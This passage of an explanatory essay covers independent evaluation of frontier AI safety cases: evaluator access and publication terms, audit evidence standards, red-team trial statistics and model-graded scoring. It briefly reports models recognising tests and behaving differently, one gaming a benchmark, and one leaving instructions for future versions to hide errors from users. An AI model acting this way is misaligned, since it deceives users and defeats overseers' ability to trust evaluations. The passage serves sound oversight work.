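Under the third heading, analytic autonomy, SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, and presumably errors, but it does not decide what the results mean.

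The fourth heading, transparent methods and results, covers the details a reader needs to interpret a score. SecureBio discloses which evaluations it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, and the results. It also gives the dates of its access and explains how any insufficient access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

Some of those details would be dangerous to publish, so the fifth heading covers the protection of sensitive information. Redaction means removing information from a report at the developer's request or by agreement. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone do harm, and it may consult academics, civil society and governments about the potentially harmful material. Developers cannot redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether each redaction materially affects the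 conclusions, so readers know how much to trust them.

SecureBio also keeps holdout sets, which are tasks it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on tasks it has shared. Much higher scores on the shared tasks would suggest the model had learned them in advance. Developers may not train on any of SecureBio's tests, and they receive only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. Where publication is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the company's, and publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

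All of this is SecureBio's description of its own conduct, under a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. An evaluator's adoption of AEF-1 also doesn't bind the developer. Anthropic has put SecureBio in a tier whose members need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, so approval is a realistic possibility. But if Anthropic withheld approval, SecureBio's rule against redacting unfavourable findings would be of little use, because no report would be published.

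### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The table compares the two, based on NDTV, the announcements that thezvi quotes, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Arrangement | Access | Can the developer block publication? | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation; SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Covered by the approval |
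| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | No | Anthropic may redact; the evaluator may challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six METR staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No | Narrow categories only; METR may challenge them publicly without revealing the content |
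| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning traces and approved staff, for agreed claims, models and periods | Only findings that rest on staff discussions | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings | OpenAI removes confidential information first |
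| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large run | METR may publish after redaction | OpenAI removes confidential information first |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce may publish after redaction | OpenAI removes confidential information first |

The clearest difference is in access to employees. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak to employees the company has approved and can propose others. If an unapproved employee makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and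 none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs. If OpenAI declines and the logs lie outside the agreed period, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

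The rule has a reasonable purpose, since people misremember and an evaluator should look for better evidence than one person's memory. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate. But the rule gives the company the most control over facts that were never written down, which are largely what an evaluator interviews staff to learn.

OpenAI had tried stricter terms in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary,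 which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

These terms suited a pilot whose main reader was OpenAI, which could use all 61 pages. They would not suit a sign-off for the public on the repaired system, because no outsider had tested the repairs. The November terms are better in one respect, because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

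A report that covers several companies can also depend on their consent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the participants' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This procedure gives the evaluator information that companies might have withheld from a public inquiry, but the participants decide how much of it the public sees.

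The bias would be worse if a participant could read its private report and then withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part. Suppose ten companies join, the evaluator finds serious problems at two, and those two withdraw. The public report could then be accurate in every sentence but show no serious problems at eight companies, when the evaluator had found them at two of ten. To prevent this, the evaluator can publish the list of participants before the work begins, or at least reserve the right to say how many withdrew and at what stage.

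### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

An evaluator's right to interview staff is of little use if the staff are afraid to talk. By 8 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which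 he denies. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI disputes this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier statement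 that refers to the mishandling of information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI has not described the breach, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

The public record does not show which account is right. The researchers cannot rebut an unspecified charge, and OpenAI may have a legitimate reason for not specifying it. Whoever is right, the effect on other staff matters to an evaluator. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to disclose will probably say less, and the evaluator will not know what it missed. The requirement to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee contacts Apollo makes this worse, because an employee with a complaint about the company could not discuss it with Apollo privately.

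The evaluator should settle rules for the developer's staff as well as for itself. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. The agreement can state what employees may discuss, which subjects need permission and who gives it, and can promise that nobody will be disciplined for following these rules. A developer such as OpenAI could still dismiss someone who had actually leaked secrets, and its other employees would know what they could safely say.

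### Employee-level access and trade secrets

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Korbak called the November terms a quiet retreat from that promise. The newsletter Thezvi also says they fall short, though it welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers the investigations valuable. According to UA.News, Apollo described its agreement as an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

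Apollo Research has argued for more access to training in particular, and its *Scheming research* lists an essay entitled *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*. Its OpenAI assignment helps to show why, since Apollo will judge whether training rewarded subversion and whether models attempted it during the company's internal use. Nobody can establish either by questioning a finished model, which may behave differently under test. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this itself, but an outsider with access only to the released model might never have discovered it.

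Full access would give evaluators more than the records Apollo has requested. They can use a fixed list of documents to test the claims they already have in mind, but if they can browse internal messages, attend meetings and question anyone, they may discover that a claim is badly chosen.

Developers worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. This worry is serious because the same few organisations work for competing companies. METR, for example, has six people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Evaluators and developers can't simply agree to exclude trade secrets, because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

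Precautions can reduce the danger of leaks without reducing what the evaluator sees. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small group within METR may know. Company devices that stay on the premises, as in the summer pilot, also help, although they make it harder for the evaluator to keep its own records. Neither can erase what a researcher remembers, so a design idea that fits in one sentence is harder to protect than a million lines of training logs. This makes Anthropic's decision to withhold model architecture easier to understand. Even so, evaluators may need to know the architecture, since a change in it could affect whether people can still read a model's reasoning.

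The need to protect trade secrets justifies limits on what an evaluator takes away and publishes more than limits on whom it may talk to. Anthropic's terms with METR largely follow this division, giving METR broad access inside the company and allowing narrow redactions to what it publishes. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but not the same authority, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and granted the access voluntarily.

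Evaluators need employee-level access to check claims about what happened throughout training or inside the company, because they cannot know in advance which records matter. They can check narrow claims, such as that a filter blocks a given list of requests, with less access.

### When to decline or narrow the engagement

An evaluator should decline terms that would undermine every conclusion it might reach. It should refuse the work if its fee depends on the result, if it holds shares in the developer and will not sell them, or if the developer insists on controlling the analysis. It should also refuse to issue a public sign-off if the developer can suppress unfavourable findings, or if the evaluator is not allowed to disclose the limits on its access. It can still accept a veto on publication when giving private advice, provided the agreement forbids the developer to cite that advice as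 a sign-off.

Other refusals undermine only some of the claims, so the evaluator can narrow the engagement to the rest. If it can see only one training run, its conclusions should cover only that run. If it cannot test the final safeguards, it can report on the earlier configuration and say that the released one may differ. If it may interview only employees the developer selected, it should not treat the interviews as evidence that no other problems exist.

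The evaluator should then ask whether the narrower claim would still be useful to the people relying on it. Suppose OpenAI withheld the records of how its staff used a model internally. Apollo could still report on the training data and its own tests, but not on whether the model had attempted subversion during that use. If the decision to release the model depended on that question, Apollo should decline to sign off on the safety case as a whole.

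## Testing a safety case until the evidence is enough

Once an evaluator has settled its terms, it has to decide what to test and when it may stop. American auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which requires them to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence before giving an opinion and defines "sufficient" and "appropriate". An evaluator can apply these definitions to a safety case with little change, but they don't specify how many tests to run, so it has to work that out from statistics.

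### Sufficient and appropriate

Suppose a developer wants to release a model capable enough in biology to help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a filter to block requests the model might still answer. The safety case claims that together these safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful biology requests. The developer asks an outside evaluator to give reasonable assurance that this claim is true.

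Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when a statement is more likely to be wrong, as in the audit risk model, and less corroboration when the evidence is good. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so repeating a test that measures the wrong thing doesn't help.

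A test's relevance depends on its design, timing and level of detail. A test of what the model knows has little relevance to a claim about what the safeguard blocks. Results from last month's filter are relevant only if the developer still uses that filter. A single average over all of biology may hide a weakness in one topic.

Auditors consider evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when they obtained it themselves, and when it is an original rather than a copy. They may use the company's own data only after testing that it is accurate and complete, or testing the company's controls over it. If an AI developer provides a spreadsheet of blocked requests, the evaluator should therefore compare it with the raw logs and look for test runs that the spreadsheet omits. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) also requires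 auditors to check electronic information that the company received from outside sources and gave them. The equivalent in AI would be a contractor's red-teaming results that reach the evaluator through the developer.

Evidence includes whatever contradicts the claim. If the developer's red team found no failures and the contractor found three, the evaluator has to find out why the results differ, and can't just average them or choose the better one.

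### What each kind of evidence is worth

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing a company's internal controls, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, which means repeating a test independently to see whether it gives the recorded result. An AI evaluator can add a fifth kind, tests of its own design. The table applies all five to the biology safeguard.

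| Kind of evidence | What the evaluator does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | Asks engineers how the filter works and which tests they abandoned | Whatever the engineers don't know or prefer not to mention |
| Observing | Watches the developer's red team attack the safeguard | Sessions it did not attend, when the team may be less careful |
| Reading documents | Reads test logs, filter settings and records of changes | Faults that nobody recorded |
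| Re-performing the developer's tests | Sends the same requests again and scores the answers | Attacks missing from the developer's set |
| Running its own tests | Writes new requests and scores the answers | Attacks it did not think of, and mistakes in its own scoring |

Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. An evaluator may have good reason to change the rest of the default ranking of evidence. Auditors rate documents above observation partly because businesses leave written records of what they did. But AI documents often describe what a system should do, so watching the system work may be better evidence than reading its specification. An automatic log of every request, however, would usually be better evidence than an afternoon's observation.

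The last two rows of the table suit different claims. Re-performance is the best evidence that the developer ran the tests it reports. The Frontier Model Forum notes that re-performance often exposes errors in the original code, biased scoring, or results that change when someone alters a prompt slightly. But it keeps the original design, so if the developer never tried requests in Korean, the evaluator won't either. The evaluator needs its own requests to learn whether the safeguard works.

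### From a list of claims to a stopping rule

The evaluator starts by listing the claims in the safety case. The developer's overall conclusion is that releasing the model won't give serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. This depends on the claim about the 1 in 1,000 rate and three others: that monitoring catches people who keep trying, that nobody can reach the model without its safeguard, and that the released version carries the safeguard the developer tested. The developer also claims that the filter seldom blocks legitimate researchers, which matters to customers but isn't needed for the conclusion. The evaluator marks the other four claims and spends its time on them.

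It then writes down what would defeat each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls such doubts defeaters and describes how to search for them. The people who wrote the case search first, then colleagues who had no part in it, then outsiders. The writers want to reach a particular answer, so they need opponents who are trying to find faults. The paper mentions a missile defence system in which an outside review discovered a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved put the discovery down partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

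Their checklist of common defeaters includes a key term that changes meaning between claims. In the biology case, the developer might use "harmful" to mean an open request for a weapon when it counts failures, but any useful help to an attacker when it states its conclusion. A filter could then pass the test and still let through a series of innocent-looking questions about laboratory technique. Other defeaters are requests in code or in less common languages, a scoring method that misses technical help, and a change of filter just before release.

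For each defeater, the evaluator chooses a test that could confirm or refute it. If the defeater can be neither confirmed nor refuted, Barrett and colleagues leave the claim marked as unsupported, along with every higher claim that relies on it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes how some safety engineers also record the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. This score is useful for tracking unfinished work but is a poor measure of confidence. A team that thought of only three easy doubts and resolved them all would score higher than a more imaginative team, which might resolve 10 out of 12.

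Before the first trial, the evaluator should also write down its stopping rule: what counts as a failure, how many trials it will run, how confident it must be, and what it will do if a failure occurs. Otherwise it can keep running trials until the results look good, then stop.

### How many trials the biology claim needs

In each trial the evaluator sends one harmful request and a grader, either a person or a program, decides whether the answer gave real help. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that one trial is clean is 0.999. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. For 95% confidence, the evaluator wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a safeguard as bad as 1 in 1,000 would rarely produce a clean run. Solving for n gives:

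n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

For the biology claim, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995 trials. Kaur (2026) gives the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and notes that the mathematics behind it has been in the medical literature since 1983.

The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 90% of them, a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 will appear to fail 0.9 times in 1,000, and the evaluator has to use that lower rate in the formula.

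| Confidence | Clean trials needed with a perfect grader | Clean trials needed if the grader catches 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,609 | 1,788 |
| 95% | 2,995 | 3,328 |
| 99% | 4,603 | 5,115 |

The evaluator in the example chooses 95% confidence and has a grader that catches 90% of failures. The evaluator runs 3,400 trials, slightly more than it needs, and records no failures. With a perfect grader, that result would give an upper bound of 0.88 failures per 1,000 requests. Because the grader catches only 90% of failures, the evaluator divides by 0.9, which raises the bound to about 0.98, just under the limit in the claim.

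The result means that a safeguard with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. To calculate that chance, the evaluator would also have to say how likely the claim seemed before the test.

Whether 95% is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator would need 9,204 trials without a failure to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, because that many would shift the odds by a factor of 100. With 3,400 trials, the odds would shift by a factor of about 5.5, even if the grader were perfect.

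Requiring a test with no failures also disadvantages honest developers. If the safeguard fails once in 2,000 requests, half the rate the developer claims, 3,400 trials with this grader would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one failure. One failure would raise the upper bound to about 1.55 per 1,000, leaving the claim unproven even though it might well be true.

An evaluator in that position will be tempted to run more trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 5,270 trials at the same confidence, and it is sound if the evaluator chose it at the start. If the evaluator instead planned for 3,328 clean trials, saw one failure, and then extended the run to 5,270, a safeguard with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have two chances to pass. Its overall probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it again. If the developer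 repairs the safeguard after the failure, the earlier trials tested a different system, so the count restarts at zero.

Few published tests are large enough to support a claim like this. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, examined eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. On AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time. The same tests are adequate for more common failures, since 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. Readers can seldom do these calculations from developers' reports. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one measure of harm with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

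### What the 3,400 trials leave out

Auditors distinguish the risk that a sample happens to be unrepresentative from every other way of missing an error. The formula for n covers only the first risk. As an example of the others, the PCAOB describes an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm the debts its books say they owe. However many customers reply, the auditor won't discover debts that the company never recorded.

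It doesn't show, for instance, whether the requests resemble those of real attackers. Under *AS 1105*, an auditor who picks out suspicious items for testing cannot project the results to all the others. Similarly, testing a hundred requests that experts chose for their difficulty may reveal a weakness, but it doesn't give a failure rate. To estimate a rate, the evaluator has to define a population of requests and sample from it at random. Nobody has a list of all harmful biology requests, so the evaluator might combine a set of topics with several levels of skill and methods of disguise, then sample the combinations. The estimated rate will apply to that population.

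Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic. The developer may have kept requests that its filters blocked on earlier models, and the evaluator should ask for a sample. However, attackers who escaped notice may have written their requests differently.

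The trials may also be less independent than they look. Test writers often produce many requests by rewording a few templates, and a safeguard that blocks one version tends to block the others. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 3,400 requests came from 340 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the run would be equivalent to about 1,790 independent trials, far short of 3,328. Kaur regards this as a rough correction and recommends modelling the dependence directly with a beta-binomial distribution. On the same assumptions, that is a smaller correction, but it gives an upper bound of roughly 1.4 failures per 1,000, which is still too high.

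When an expert adapts each message to the model's last answer, the whole exchange is one trial. Counting each message separately would greatly inflate the number of trials. The opposite confusion can arise when a tester samples several answers to each prompt. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

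Attackers can also try more than once. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers submitted plain harmful prompts 100 times each, with no special attack. Single attempts seldom worked, but manual inspection found at least one success in 100 attempts for about 42% of the 50 goals. Even a well-supported claim about single requests therefore gives limited assurance unless something stops people from trying again, so the safety case also depends on its claim about monitoring.

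Finally, the tested version may differ from the released one. When auditors test a control part-way through the year and report on it at the end, the PCAOB requires them to decide what further evidence they need, based on the first results, the time that has passed and any significant changes. The evaluator can compare identifiers for the model, the filter and their settings on the last day of testing and on the day of release. A short check is enough if only the colour of the website has changed, but if the developer has retrained the filter, the evaluator has no trials of the new version.

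### How doubt adds up

Suppose the conclusion depends on four claims, and the evaluator reaches 95% confidence in each. If errors in the four are independent, the evaluator's confidence that all of them are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are not independent, the evaluator can add the four 5% doubts, which gives a total doubt of at most 20% and a joint confidence of at least 80%. Joint confidence could be as high as 95% if all four claims would fail together, but the evaluator would need evidence for that. This arithmetic is only a guide, because it treats confidence as a degree of belief, and the result of a statistical test is not strictly a degree of belief.

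*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out both rules, along with a qualitative version in which combining 15 to 25 claims held with high confidence gives medium confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried the rules on a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They needed about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall. They doubt anyone could achieve this, and the complete case would have been much larger.

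One objection is that a developer can raise its score by leaving an assumption unstated, without making the assumption any safer, because each additional claim lowers the total, as Barrett and colleagues concede. An evaluator should therefore avoid comparing two safety cases by their totals, but it can still use the calculation to plan. For 95% confidence across four independent claims, it needs about 98.7% confidence in each, and for the biology safeguard that means about 4,850 clean trials instead of 3,328.

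Developers can also reduce doubt by giving a claim several independent supports, so that the others still hold if one fails. Layered safeguards may not be independent in this way, so the evaluator has to test what each contributes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), fluently worded attacks succeeded 74% of the time against an unprotected model. A separate guard model cut that rate to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards left it within the margin of error of 74%. A safety case that counted all seven as layers of defence would have had little more than one effective layer against these attacks.

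### Drawing out what the model can do

When a tester gets no harmful answer, the safeguard may be good, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities through better prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. It takes time, which evaluators often lack. The AEF-1 standard says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

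The most useful extra evidence is a positive control, a model that the evaluator knows has the dangerous ability. Failing to find the ability in a new model is meaningful evidence that the model lacks it if the same methods find it in the control nine times in ten, but very weak evidence if they find it only one time in ten. Kaur writes that developers routinely build control models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability.

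The evaluator should also ask how often the same methods would produce a harmful result from an acceptably safe model. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, since nobody has measured them for actual campaigns, and the rate for safe models is particularly hard to estimate.

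For the biology safeguard, the evaluator can send the same 3,400 requests to a version of the model without the safeguard. If that version gives useful help on only 60% of them, then 2,040 trials tested the safeguard, and the other results were clean because the model lacked the knowledge to help. A more skilful prompt or the next version of the model might remove that protection. The comparison requires access to the model without the safeguard, which SecureBio routinely requests.

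A positive control helps a great deal against careless or hurried testing, but less against a model that hides its abilities, because the control model may not hide anything. The evaluator would then overestimate how well its methods work on the model being evaluated.

### Tests that the model recognises

The PCAOB warns auditors that people may do a job differently when someone is watching. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring whether models recognise evaluations, this can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

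Models can often tell when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research which found that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and got around it using the reasoning ability the test was meant to measure.

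It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was in a test. The model misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. But one study in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found that adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights. Another found effects that varied in size and direction from model to model. An evaluator therefore can't take a correction factor from this literature and has to investigate the specific model being evaluated.

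The easiest check is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that Anthropic reported such signs in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. These signs are a good reason to distrust the affected trials, but their absence proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

As a stronger check, the evaluator can mix the test transcripts with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the tests are probably realistic, though the model could be hiding its ability to distinguish them. If it does well, the evaluator still has to find out whether recognising a test changes how the model behaves. An evaluator with access to the model's internal workings can weaken the signals associated with recognising a test and run the trials again.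 A jump in failures would defeat the claim. An unchanged result gives some reassurance, but only if the intervention removed the recognition itself and not just the model's mentions of it.

The biology safeguard allows a simpler precaution. Its filter is separate from the model and is unlikely to treat tests differently from real requests unless it is itself a capable model. The evaluator can therefore count how many requests the filter stopped and how many got past it and were refused by the model. If the filter stopped 3,300 of 3,400 requests, the model's recognition of the test could have affected only the other 100. This is a much smaller problem, but it still matters. If the model would have given helpful answers to four of those 100 in real use, the failure rate would be above 1 in 1,000.

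When none of these checks settles the matter, the evaluator can narrow the claim. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure, TRACE, that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. For the biology safeguard, the restricted claim might cover only the filter.

### Graders that are themselves models

Few evaluators can pay biologists to read 3,400 answers, so they often use another model to grade them, and its mistakes can make the result wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, different scoring methods gave sharply different success rates for the same answers, and some gave high scores to gibberish because it did not contain a refusal.

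A grader can also refuse to score some responses, as the main grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did for 240 of 8,003. These were substantive answers of about the usual length, and none was a refusal by the tested model. Counting them as safe would have understated the attackers' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. At the same refusal rate of about 3%, roughly 100 of the evaluator's 3,400 trials would have no score. A person has to read those, because a single failure among them would end the clean run.

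To measure a grader's accuracy, the evaluator needs answers that experts have already labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

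Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%. If it flags 50 of 3,400 answers, the corrected rate is about 5.3 failures per 1,000. If it flags 20, the corrected rate is minus 4.6 per 1,000, which is impossible. Even if the safeguard never failed, this grader would typically raise about 34 false alarms, enough to hide a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately and notes that the estimate becomes much less certain as the grader gets worse.

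The evaluator can have experts read every answer the grader flags to remove false alarms, since there will be only a few dozen. The only correction left is then to divide by the grader's sensitivity, as in the calculation of the 0.98 bound. Missed failures are harder to deal with because they look the same as clean trials.

The sensitivity figure is an estimate. If the grader caught 90 of 100 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 84%. At 84%, 3,400 clean trials give an upper bound of about 1.05 failures per 1,000, and the claim no longer passes. The evaluator would need to test the grader on roughly 800 known failures, with 90% caught, to keep the bound below 1 per 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include this uncertainty.

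The known failures must also resemble the ones the grader will have to detect. An unguarded version of the model can supply plenty of harmful answers, but if most of them are blatant, the grader will seem more sensitive than it is. Experts can check for this by reading a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. If one in 100 of those answers is harmful, reading 300 would probably reveal the problem. If the grader missed only three harmful answers in the whole run, which is enough to matter here, the sample would probably include none of them, so the evaluator still needs an accurate measurement of the grader's sensitivity.

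## Choosing and wording the conclusion

After testing, the evaluator must summarize its evidence in a few sentences that other people will rely on. Financial auditors choose from four forms of conclusion. Evaluators of safety cases can use the same four, but they must use a different way of judging how far a problem spreads.

### Four forms and how to choose between them

ISAE 3000, the standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, provides for four kinds of conclusion. The evaluator gives an unqualified conclusion when it finds the claim supported and has no significant reservations. It gives a qualified conclusion when it accepts the claim "except for" a named problem, and an adverse conclusion when it rejects the claim. It issues a disclaimer when it could not obtain enough evidence to conclude anything.

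The choice of conclusion depends on whether the evidence contradicts a claim or is missing, and on how much of the case the problem affects. Auditors call a problem pervasive if it affects more than one part of the subject, or a single part that makes up a large share of the whole.

| | Problem confined to one part | Problem pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence contradicts a claim** | Qualified | Adverse |
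| **Evidence is missing** | Qualified | Disclaimer |

After an adverse conclusion, the developer has to repair the safeguard or withdraw the claim. A disclaimer instead requires it to provide access or time, so it isn't a milder way to express an adverse conclusion. If the evaluator lacks evidence on one point and has found an error on another, ISAE 3000 requires the evaluator to describe both, so a disclaimer can't be used to avoid mentioning the error.

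Pervasiveness works differently in a safety case than in a financial audit. An error in a company's travel expenses leaves the rest of its accounts usable, but a safety case's conclusion can fail because one short claim is wrong. For example, if anyone can access a biology model without its filter, the filter's failure rate hardly matters. The evaluator should therefore trace the argument from the failed claim up to the conclusion, and treat the problem as pervasive if the conclusion no longer follows, however few pages the claim occupies.

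### Wordings for the biology safeguard

In the biology example, a clean run of 3,400 trials supports the claim that the safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the evaluator's grader would catch about three failures on average. The chance of it catching seven or more would be below 4%, so seven expert-confirmed failures would contradict the claim.

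One to six failures does neither, so the evaluator should plan a new, larger run if it has time and otherwise disclaim a conclusion.

The table gives short wordings for five possible outcomes. The first assumes that the evaluator has measured its grader accurately and that experts have read the answers the grader refused to score.

| Outcome | Form | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
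| No failures | Unqualified | "In our opinion, the safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful biology requests." | "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the safeguards let through 1 in 1,000 harmful biology requests or more." |
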